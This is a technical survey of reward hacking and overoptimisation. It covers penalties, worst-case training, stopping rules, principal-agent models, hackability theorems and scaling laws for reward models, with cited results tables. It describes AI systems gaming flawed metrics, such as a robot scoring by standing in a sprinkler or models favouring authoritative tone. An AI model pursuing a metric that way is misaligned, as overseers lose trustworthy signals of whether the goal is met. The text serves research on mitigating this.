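- In pandemic control, the metric omits the political cost of restrictions.
- In diabetes treatment, the metric emphasises the cost of insulin and the goal is the patient's health.
- For the chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the metric and one with 8 billion stands in for the goal.
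- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also scores highly by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table shows the median goal value over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
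| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

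Without a penalty, performance on the goal fell far below that of the base policy in every setting. Including situations in the penalty made the largest difference in diabetes treatment, where it achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the goal itself. Chi-squared usually did slightly better than KL, but in the pandemic setting, a version that penalised only the change in situations scored −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with chi-squared.

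For the chatbot, the main advantage of chi-squared over KL was that it was easier to tune. It beat the base policy at five of the nine strengths tried, compared with two for KL. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained chatbots' answers with the base model's, the chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs had a similar median, 51.5%, but one of them won only 12% of the time.

These results show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose each strength by measuring the goal, which a developer may not be able to do. In traffic control, reducing the KL penalty on actions from its best strength to the next lower strength tried worsened the result from −1.33 to −45.72. Most of the best strengths for the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions were also too low for the theorem's guarantee to hold unless the correlation was at least 0.98, so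 much of the success is evidence about these five settings rather than a consequence of the theorem.

### Training for the worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the sharper bound, the one with √(χ² − z²), and trains policies to maximise it directly. This amounts to choosing the policy that does best if the goal is the least favourable one with the given correlation with the metric. The paper also reruns the earlier method for comparison. The worst-case figures below are in standard deviations of the goal, relative to the base policy.

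| | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, base policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| Goal, earlier method | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| Goal, worst-case method | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Worst case, earlier method | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| Worst case, worst-case method | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 | −1.37 |

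The worst-case method improved the goal in all five settings. The earlier method did slightly worse than the base policy in the pandemic setting, but it achieved more of the goal than the worst-case method in traffic control, tomato watering and the chatbot. Preparing for an unfavourable goal usually gives worse results when the actual goal is milder.

All the worst-case figures are negative, so the bound didn't guarantee an improvement for any of these policies. The base policy's worst case is zero because it involves no shift. The new method was trying to maximise the worst case, and leaving the base policy alone would have scored better, which suggests that the training or its estimates of the shift were far from perfect. Nobody can calculate the shift exactly in such large settings, so both methods estimate it with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu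 and colleagues found that the earlier work had trained this network too little.

Their method also requires a value for r, the correlation between the metric and the goal. In traffic control, they tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy better than the base. They suggest measuring the goal on a sample of the base policy's behaviour and using the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. If an editor finds a correlation of 0.9 in fifty drafts, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 0.94, and at the lower end the formula permits about 27 drafts. Using the lower end helps with ordinary sampling error but not with rare disasters. If the sample contains no fabricated story, the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the formula seems to permit any number of drafts.

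A narrower set of possible goals makes the guarantee more useful. In a variant of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. With the metric's features, the worst case is positive, at 0.20 in traffic control and 0.65 in the pandemic setting. But when they use the features of the real goal, some of which are missing from the metric, the worst case is negative again, at −0.12 and −0.17 respectively.

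### Cases the base distribution never produces

The guarantee doesn't cover any option that the base distribution never produces. Such an option has no effect on the correlation r, whether it is excellent or disastrous. If the optimised process produces it even occasionally, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Suppose none of the magazine's writers has ever submitted an undercover investigation. The editor can't use the correlation between score and quality in their past work to judge whether a high-scoring investigation would be any good.

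Staying within the guarantee therefore limits optimisation to outputs the base distribution already produces at least occasionally. If one in 10,000 of its drafts is outstanding, no method with a chi-squared divergence of 24, about that of best-of-50, can raise the share of outstanding drafts above 5%. The guarantee is most useful when the base can already do good work but does so unreliably. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, for any correlation below 1, there are settings where a policy improves both metric and goal without doing anything new, yet their theorem gives no policy a positive lower bound on improvement in the goal.

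KL penalties involve the same trade-off. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that they keep the metric accurate by keeping the model near its starting point, which also limits how much the model can learn. It proposes steering training towards outputs on which the metric is accurate instead, however far they are from the starting point.

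Sometimes no penalty strength makes the better policy score highest. Suppose a better policy gains 10 points on the metric at a distance of 4 from the base, while a policy that exploits the metric gains 20 points at a distance of 5. If the penalty is λ times the distance, the better policy beats the base only if λ is below 2.5, and beats the exploiting policy only if λ is above 10. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in several small grid worlds by comparing a safe starting policy, one trained on the flawed metric and one trained on the goal. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked the policy trained on the goal above both of the others.

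### A rule for when to stop

A developer can stop training on the metric before the goal could start to fall, instead of adding a penalty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop from the geometry of the problem.

They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces. The average metric and the average goal are both linear functions of the coordinates, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the two directions, ignoring movement that no change of policy can produce. If θ is zero, the metric and the goal rank all policies in the same order.

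From a starting point inside the solid, training can first move the policy straight in the metric's direction, and the goal rises too as long as θ is less than 90°. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face because frequencies can't be negative. The metric then rises more slowly, and the goal may fall.

Suppose the metric is rising at a fraction s of its fastest rate per unit of distance. The policy is then moving at an angle of arccos(s) to the metric's direction. The goal's direction could be up to θ further away, so the goal is certain to rise only if arccos(s) + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as

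s > sin θ.

Training should stop when s, the metric's rate of increase as a fraction of its fastest rate, drops below sin θ. This limit is 17% for angles up to 10°, 50% for angles up to 30°, and 87% for angles up to 60°. When training always takes the steepest available path, s can only decrease, so the danger grows as training continues.

The stopping rule is closely related to the correlation guarantee. If r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine. The condition z > √(1 − r²) √χ² then requires the metric's gain per unit of distance to exceed that sine, where the distance is √χ². The guarantee applies to the whole shift from the base distribution, while the stopping rule applies to each step. Chi-squared also gives more weight to movement towards cases that the base policy rarely visits.

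Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds and other small artificial environments, with randomly generated goals and with metrics at various angles to them. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

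The rule gives up this much because it stops as soon as any goal within the permitted angle could fall, even though most of those goals would still be rising. In about four-fifths of the cases there was no fall to prevent. The goal fell in the other 19.3%, but that share depends on the metrics and environments, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

The developer also has to supply an upper limit for the angle θ. If the limit is too high, training stops earlier than necessary, and if it is too low, performance on the goal can fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the goal, where available, and recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a fall in performance is essential.

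## Checking what the metric leaves out

A metric can measure part of a goal perfectly and still do harm because it leaves out the rest. Suppose the magazine's reader learns to score prose without error but can't tell whether a draft's facts are correct. If the editor pays writers for high scores, the writers may spend less time checking facts.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave economists their standard model of this problem. One of its examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

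In a simple version of the model, a writer puts effort e₁ into the prose and e₂ into checking facts. The goal and the metric are

G = e₁ + w e₂ and M = e₁,

where w is the value of a unit of checking compared with a unit of work on the prose. The writer's effort has a cost of

(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + k e₁e₂.

The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one makes the other more tiring, as when both have to fit into the same week. If k is negative, work on one makes the other easier. For example, interviewing more people might help with both the prose and the facts.

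The editor pays a for each unit of e₁. The writer also cares about accuracy, and this is worth b to the writer for each unit of e₂. Without some motive of this kind, there would be no checking for the payment to displace. The writer increases each kind of effort until the cost of a little more equals the reward:

e₁ + k e₂ = a and e₂ + k e₁ = b.

The second equation gives e₂ = b − k e₁, so each extra unit of work on the prose displaces k units of checking. The goal is therefore

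G = w b + (1 − w k) e₁.

Solving the two equations gives e₁ = (a − k b)/(1 − k²), which rises with the payment. So while both efforts are positive, a higher payment raises the goal exactly when w k is less than 1.

With k = 0.5 and b = 1, the results are:

| Payment a | Prose e₁ | Checking e₂ | Goal if w = 1 | Goal if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
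| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The payment helps if checking is worth as much as prose and hurts if it is worth three times as much, even though the writer's behaviour and scores are the same in both cases. If the tasks are complementary (k is negative), the payment always helps. With k = −0.5 and w = 3, each extra unit of work on the prose adds half a unit of checking and raises the goal by 2.5.

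Once checking reaches zero, it can't fall any further, so a still higher payment raises the goal again. With w = 3, a payment of 3 brings the goal back to 3. The goal recovers only if an unchecked article is still worth something. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider work that is worthless without the unmeasured part. If the worker can move effort freely between tasks, the best contract for such work is a fixed wage. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and such a clause would be easy to write. The homeowner can't measure the builder's attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would take effort away from it.

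If the writer's effort also counts as a cost, their formula for the best payment becomes

a = (1 − w k) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the score and r is the writer's dislike of risk. Noise makes the best payment smaller but never changes its sign. With w = 3 and k = 0.5 the best payment is negative, which would mean charging writers for good prose. Since writers could easily write worse to avoid the charge, the practical answer is not to reward the score at all, even though it is perfectly accurate.

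An editor can estimate k by fact-checking a sample of articles before and after introducing the payment. If w k is greater than 1, the editor doesn't have to give up on incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. The magazine could pay writers by score and hire a fact-checker on a salary.

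Another option is to choose people who already care about the unmeasured task. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers who are biased towards the tasks the firm measures poorly, because it can then reward the other tasks strongly. The paper suggests that this is why companies with environmental and social commitments hire chief executives who share those commitments but hardly tie their pay to them. In the writer's case, a larger b keeps checking above zero for longer, but it doesn't change the condition w k < 1 if every unit of checking is worth the same. If checking has diminishing returns, a conscientious writer's last hour of checking is worth less, so w is smaller and the payment is more likely to help.

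### Distortion as an angle

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, its risk and its distortion. Risk comes from noise. Distortion is the angle between what moves the metric and what moves the goal. In the writer's case, a unit of each kind of effort adds (1, w) to the goal and (1, 0) to the metric, so the angle θ satisfies

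cos θ = 1/√(1 + w²).

The angle θ between the metric and the goal is 45° for w = 1 and 72° for w = 3. If the tasks don't interact, a payment moves effort in the metric's direction, and the goal rises as long as θ is less than 90°. But a large angle wastes much of the effort. If payment is the writer's only motive and there is no noise, the best payment achieves cos²θ of the net benefit that a perfect metric would bring, which is 50% for w = 1 and 10% for w = 3.

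When the tasks interact, checking falls as work on the prose rises, so effort moves in the direction (1, −k) instead. With k = 0.5, the angle between this direction and the goal's is 72° for w = 1 and 98° for w = 3. The payment does harm when w = 3 because the angle is greater than 90°.

A high correlation among existing articles doesn't guarantee a small angle, because it may only reflect quiet weeks when writers had time for both tasks.

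### When everything draws on the same resources

The writer's concern for accuracy limits the damage, at least for a while. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimiser with no such concern. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot changes the world to raise a metric that depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

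Wherever the robot finally settles, every attribute the metric omits must be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the metric includes, so the metric would not have been at its maximum.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The goal is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The metric includes only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Suppose these two start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the metric keeps rising, from 4 to 14.1. The goal first rises from 17.6 to 20, where all four attributes equal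 5, and then falls to 14.1, where diversity and well-being are zero.

The loss stops there because, with a sum of squares, pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases without this limit, in which the goal can end up below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the metric includes. It needs two further conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can ensure this, if the benefit of each attribute relative to the resources it uses shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.
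- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

If a unit of revenue were always worth three times as much as a unit of well-being and the two traded one for one, the first condition would fail, and sacrificing well-being for revenue would be right at every stage. If the only omitted attribute were the variety of fonts, the second condition would fail, because losing all of that variety would do little harm. Omitting an attribute is dangerous when the attribute matters more as it becomes scarcer and nothing stops it from becoming very scarce.

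One objection to the model is that real changes often improve several things at once. Better research software, for example, could help the magazine's writers with both prose and facts. The model allows this while there are unused resources, and the objection is strongest early in optimisation, when there is still waste to remove. Once that waste is gone, further gains on the metric have to take resources from something it leaves out.

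But the model also excludes cases where the metric depends on the omitted attribute. If readers stop trusting the magazine after too many mistakes and score its articles lower, high scores require some accuracy, and optimisation will not drive accuracy to its minimum. This corresponds to a negative k in the writer's case. This dependence protects accuracy only as far as accuracy raises the score, which may be well short of what the editor wants.

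### Updating the metric along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person replace the metric at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot's behaviour has no limits, because in the worst case the robot would destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first update. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise the metric. The person should then include in the metric the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, this benefit is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. It starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so shifting resources towards the first two is an improvement. When all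 four attributes reach 5, their benefits are equal and no choice of two attributes guarantees a further gain, so the person should stop the robot, which would have continued past this point with a fixed metric.

If the robot can also hold everything outside the metric constant, the metric should cover only two attributes at a time, the one that currently brings the most benefit per extra unit of resources and the one that brings the least. The robot then moves resources from the second to the first. If returns diminish, repeating this leads to the best possible state.

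These guarantees hold only if the robot moves slowly compared with the updates and doesn't interfere with them. The person must also know how much each attribute currently matters, including attributes outside the metric. Updating therefore helps when someone can see all the important attributes but can't write a complete formula for them in advance. It helps much less with the community's well-being if nobody can tell whether that well-being is falling. An editor who changes the bonus scheme every month still has to check some facts to know which way to change it.

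### Metrics that are safe under every improvement

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates when a metric can leave something out and still be safe, meaning that no increase in the metric could lower the goal. The paper calls a metric and a goal "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 toward the goal. A metric that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms. It sometimes gives a better set the same score as a worse one, but never a lower score. A metric that counts only the attic is not safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

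Even the first metric fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic one day in ten. Another cleans the attic two days in ten and does nothing else. The metric ranks the second policy higher, at 0.2 against 0.1, although the second policy scores only 0.2 on the goal and the first scores 1.1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when all such random policies are available, the metric is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the metric or the goal gives every policy the same value. If we represent policies by how often they take each action, as in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, the metric and the goal each have a direction of fastest increase. If these directions differ, some change of policy raises the metric and lowers the goal, and there is always room to make such a change among all random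 policies. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because there is still room to move in every direction.

Because there are gaps between the policies in a finite list, a metric that matches the goal can be tilted slightly until two policies tie. The metric then no longer distinguishes those two, but it ranks no pair in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues concluded that every finite list of policies has a safe metric of this kind, as long as the policies don't all behave identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any metric that distinguishes between any of the policies must rank them either exactly as the goal does or in exactly the reverse order.

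An editor with a shortlist of five articles could therefore use an incomplete metric safely after checking that it ranks no pair in the wrong order. A developer training a language model is in a different position, because small changes to the model's probabilities can move it in a vast number of directions.

The theorem shows only that some change in policy would raise the metric while harming the goal, and training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Under it, a dishwashing metric is hackable if a policy could solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though training a dishwashing robot is unlikely to produce such a policy. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" therefore goes further than their proof, and they note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies*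 calls this definition too restrictive and requires only that the metric correlate with the goal under a base policy.

### How much information a metric needs

A metric that leaves things out contains less information about the goal than a complete one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information a metric needs for an extremely capable optimiser to pursue it safely. The optimiser knows exactly how the world responds to each policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected metric value. The designer fixes the metric beforehand, and it depends only on the outcome, not on how the optimiser brings it about.

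They argue that such an optimiser can do far more harm than an incompetent one. An untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between the two robots' results.

To stay at or above V, the metric must contain at least

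(1/p) × [ V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about the goal. Here q is low if optimising an arbitrary metric usually turns out badly. In the paper's simplest case, where outcomes are either safe or unsafe, q is the share that are safe. The number p is the chance that a capable optimiser could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to achieve.

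The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the metric has to identify many safe outcomes to make it likely that at least one will be possible.

If V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the metric needs about 4 million bits, or only 500 kilobytes. With p at one in a trillion, it needs 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far larger. They define an outcome as the whole future course of events as the optimiser observes it. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the metric might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish this rough estimate of the size of the inputs.

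The theorem also makes strong assumptions about outcomes. It treats each outcome's value as an independent draw from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, however similar. It also assumes that knowing which outcomes are achievable gives no information about which are good. Real preferences have much more structure, for example because someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them.

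Marklund and colleagues partly address this by grouping outcomes so that all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The same formula then applies, with p as the chance of reaching the easiest group. They argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But a broad group, such as all the futures in which the electricity grid keeps running normally, might be reachable nearly every time. If p were 0.9, the metric would need fewer than 5 bits. The number of bits required therefore depends largely on whether human preferences divide possible futures into a few broad groups or a vast number of narrow ones, which the theorem does not establish.

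Even a very uninformative metric can be useful if the optimiser's capability is limited. Marklund and colleagues model this limit by starting with policies chosen without knowledge of the goal or the world, then reweighting them by exp(βM), where M is now each policy's expected metric. They proved that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a metric that carries no more information than that and still improves the goal when optimised at some level of pressure. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they achieve the goal.

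The covariance rule for small pushes explains why, since even a little information about the goal can make the covariance positive. If the assumptions of both theorems hold, the same metric can improve the goal under light optimisation and lead to catastrophe under an extremely capable optimiser. Neither theorem gives the pressure at which the improvement ends, and a badly chosen metric may not improve the goal at any pressure.

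## Deciding how far to optimise against a learned reward model

Researchers have measured how far they can optimise a language model against a metric before it starts to do worse on the goal. The metric is usually the score from a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer they prefer. The usual next step, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, is to fit a Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a score r, and

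P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

The formula predicts that people will prefer one answer to another 73% of the time if it scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

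The developer can then use the scores for best-of-n, or for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to raise its average score minus a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues point out that reward models learn to favour features that often won approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. Optimisation produces more of these features whether or not the answers improve.

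### A larger model in place of people

Using human judgements to measure how the goal changes with optimisation pressure would be very expensive, because the differences are small and each level of pressure needs its own sample. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against one of the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the goal.

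This design measures only the gap between two reward models, not the gap between the gold model and what people want. People's own judgements can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models' errors may be correlated. If both models overrate long answers, longer answers will count as an improvement, and the gold score may keep rising after real quality has started to fall.

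### The curves found in 2022

Gao and colleagues optimised GPT-3 models, mostly one with 1.2 billion parameters. With x as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the average gold score:

best-of-n: x(a − bx)

reinforcement learning: x(a − b log x)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. A larger b makes the goal start to fall sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite.

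The formulas imply that stopping early sacrifices little of the possible gain. At a quarter of the KL divergence where the goal peaks, best-of-n has already achieved 75% of the peak gain, and reinforcement learning 85%. For example, if the goal peaks at 1,100 draws with best-of-n, 11 draws achieve three quarters of the possible improvement. Going too far is worse, because the whole gain is lost at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

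Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the score on the goal peaked after more optimisation and at a higher value. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the reward models hardly did better than guessing (a loss of 0.693). The loss reached 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

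A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't give a better gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings. OpenAI reported that, in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before performance on the true goal began to fall. These figures describe models from several years ago, so a developer today would have to measure the curve again.

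Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference methods, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are treated as the goal. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

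### What a given number of comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that each possible answer has a goal value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how often a comparison is useful for other prompts. The base policy chooses among suitable answers without knowing their goal values. With D comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can beat the base policy's average by more than

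σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pD) } ).

The proof establishes one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. The KL limit uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under the optimised distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base distribution. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's goal value exceeds the average, where t is any positive number. Goal values are normal under the base policy, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and

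t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives a limit on the gain for every t. The tightest one comes from t = √(2K)/σ and is σ√(2K).

For the data limit, note that D comparisons involve at most 2D answers. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the goal value of the best suitable answer among those compared, measured from the overall average, or zero if that is higher. On average, at most 2pD of the compared answers are suitable. Since exp(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all of these answers, its average is at most (1 + 2pD) exp(t²σ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so

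t × average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pD) + t²σ²/2.

This is the same inequality as before with log(1 + 2pD) in place of K, so the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pD)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the limit by choosing about √(2D) answers and comparing every pair, which gives a full ranking. When K and the amount of useful data are both large, the gain is lower by a factor of at most about √2. The same is true for noisy labels.

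The data limit grows extremely slowly with the number of comparisons, D. Ignoring p and the constants, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log D, which means raising D to the fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion, along with four times the KL budget. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the limit by only 2.7%.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the optimisation budget K grow like log D, where D is the amount of data. Each tenfold increase in data then justifies about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. Their theorem shows only that a larger K would be wasted, although they say it risks overoptimisation. In their construction, each score is the best possible estimate of the goal given the data, so a larger budget can never lower the goal's average value. Real reward models don't give the best possible estimates,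 so overoptimisation is a risk with them.

### Testing the formula

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and grouped them into 300,000 pairs. A gold model with 70 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Then they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tried reweighting by exp(βM). In some runs they added noise by drawing the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which flipped 33.6% of them.

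The table shows how much of the variation in the peak gain each formula explains (R², where 1 is a perfect fit). Every formula has two adjustable constants.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log D | log D | √D | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
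| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to D or √D, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log D and log D. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log D for the two larger reward models but couldn't distinguish between the formulas for the smallest one. In the smallest model's noisy runs, log D fitted slightly better. The choice matters only for long extrapolations. With a thousand times more data than the largest run, √log D predicts a further gain 85% as large as the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, while log D predicts 111%.

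The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the run with 600 comparisons covered only two prompts, while the largest run covered 1,000 prompts. Much of the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts, and the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve. The fits concern the height of the peak rather than its position, so they don't test the advice about K.

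If the formula holds, the best-of-n results imply that p is below about 0.5%. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of at most 8.0 nats, so if every comparison were useful for every prompt, K would become the tighter limit after a few thousand comparisons and further data would stop helping. But the gain kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Finding the best n from a scored sample

A developer who can get gold or human scores for a sample of answers doesn't need a general law. Suppose the sample has N answers to one prompt, ranked by the metric from 1 (lowest) to N. If we draw n of them at random, the answer with rank i is the winner with probability

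C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the goal with these weights gives an estimate for every n up to N from a single sample. OpenAI used this method for WebGPT. For example, if four answers have goal values of 1, 5, 6 and 4, in order of their scores, the estimates for n = 1 to 4 are 4.0, 4.8, 4.5 and 4.0, so best-of-2 is the best choice. In practice, the developer would average the curves over many prompts.

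Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by setting the slope of the curve to zero. If g(u) is the average goal at score quantile u, their method, HedgeTune, solves

∫₀¹ g(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive above the quantile exp(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 10, answers in the top 9.5% of scores therefore count in favour of raising n, and all others count against it. The goal peaks at the value of n where the positive and negative contributions cancel.

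Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall of the goal "an inevitable property" of methods such as best-of-n in their abstract, although it is only one of the four shapes they list. Gui and colleagues proved that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than g(u), but it can still turn more than once. With g(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the goal rises until n = 4, falls until about n = 26 and then rises again towards its maximum. A solution to the equation may therefore be a trough or a minor peak, so it is safer to estimate the whole curve.

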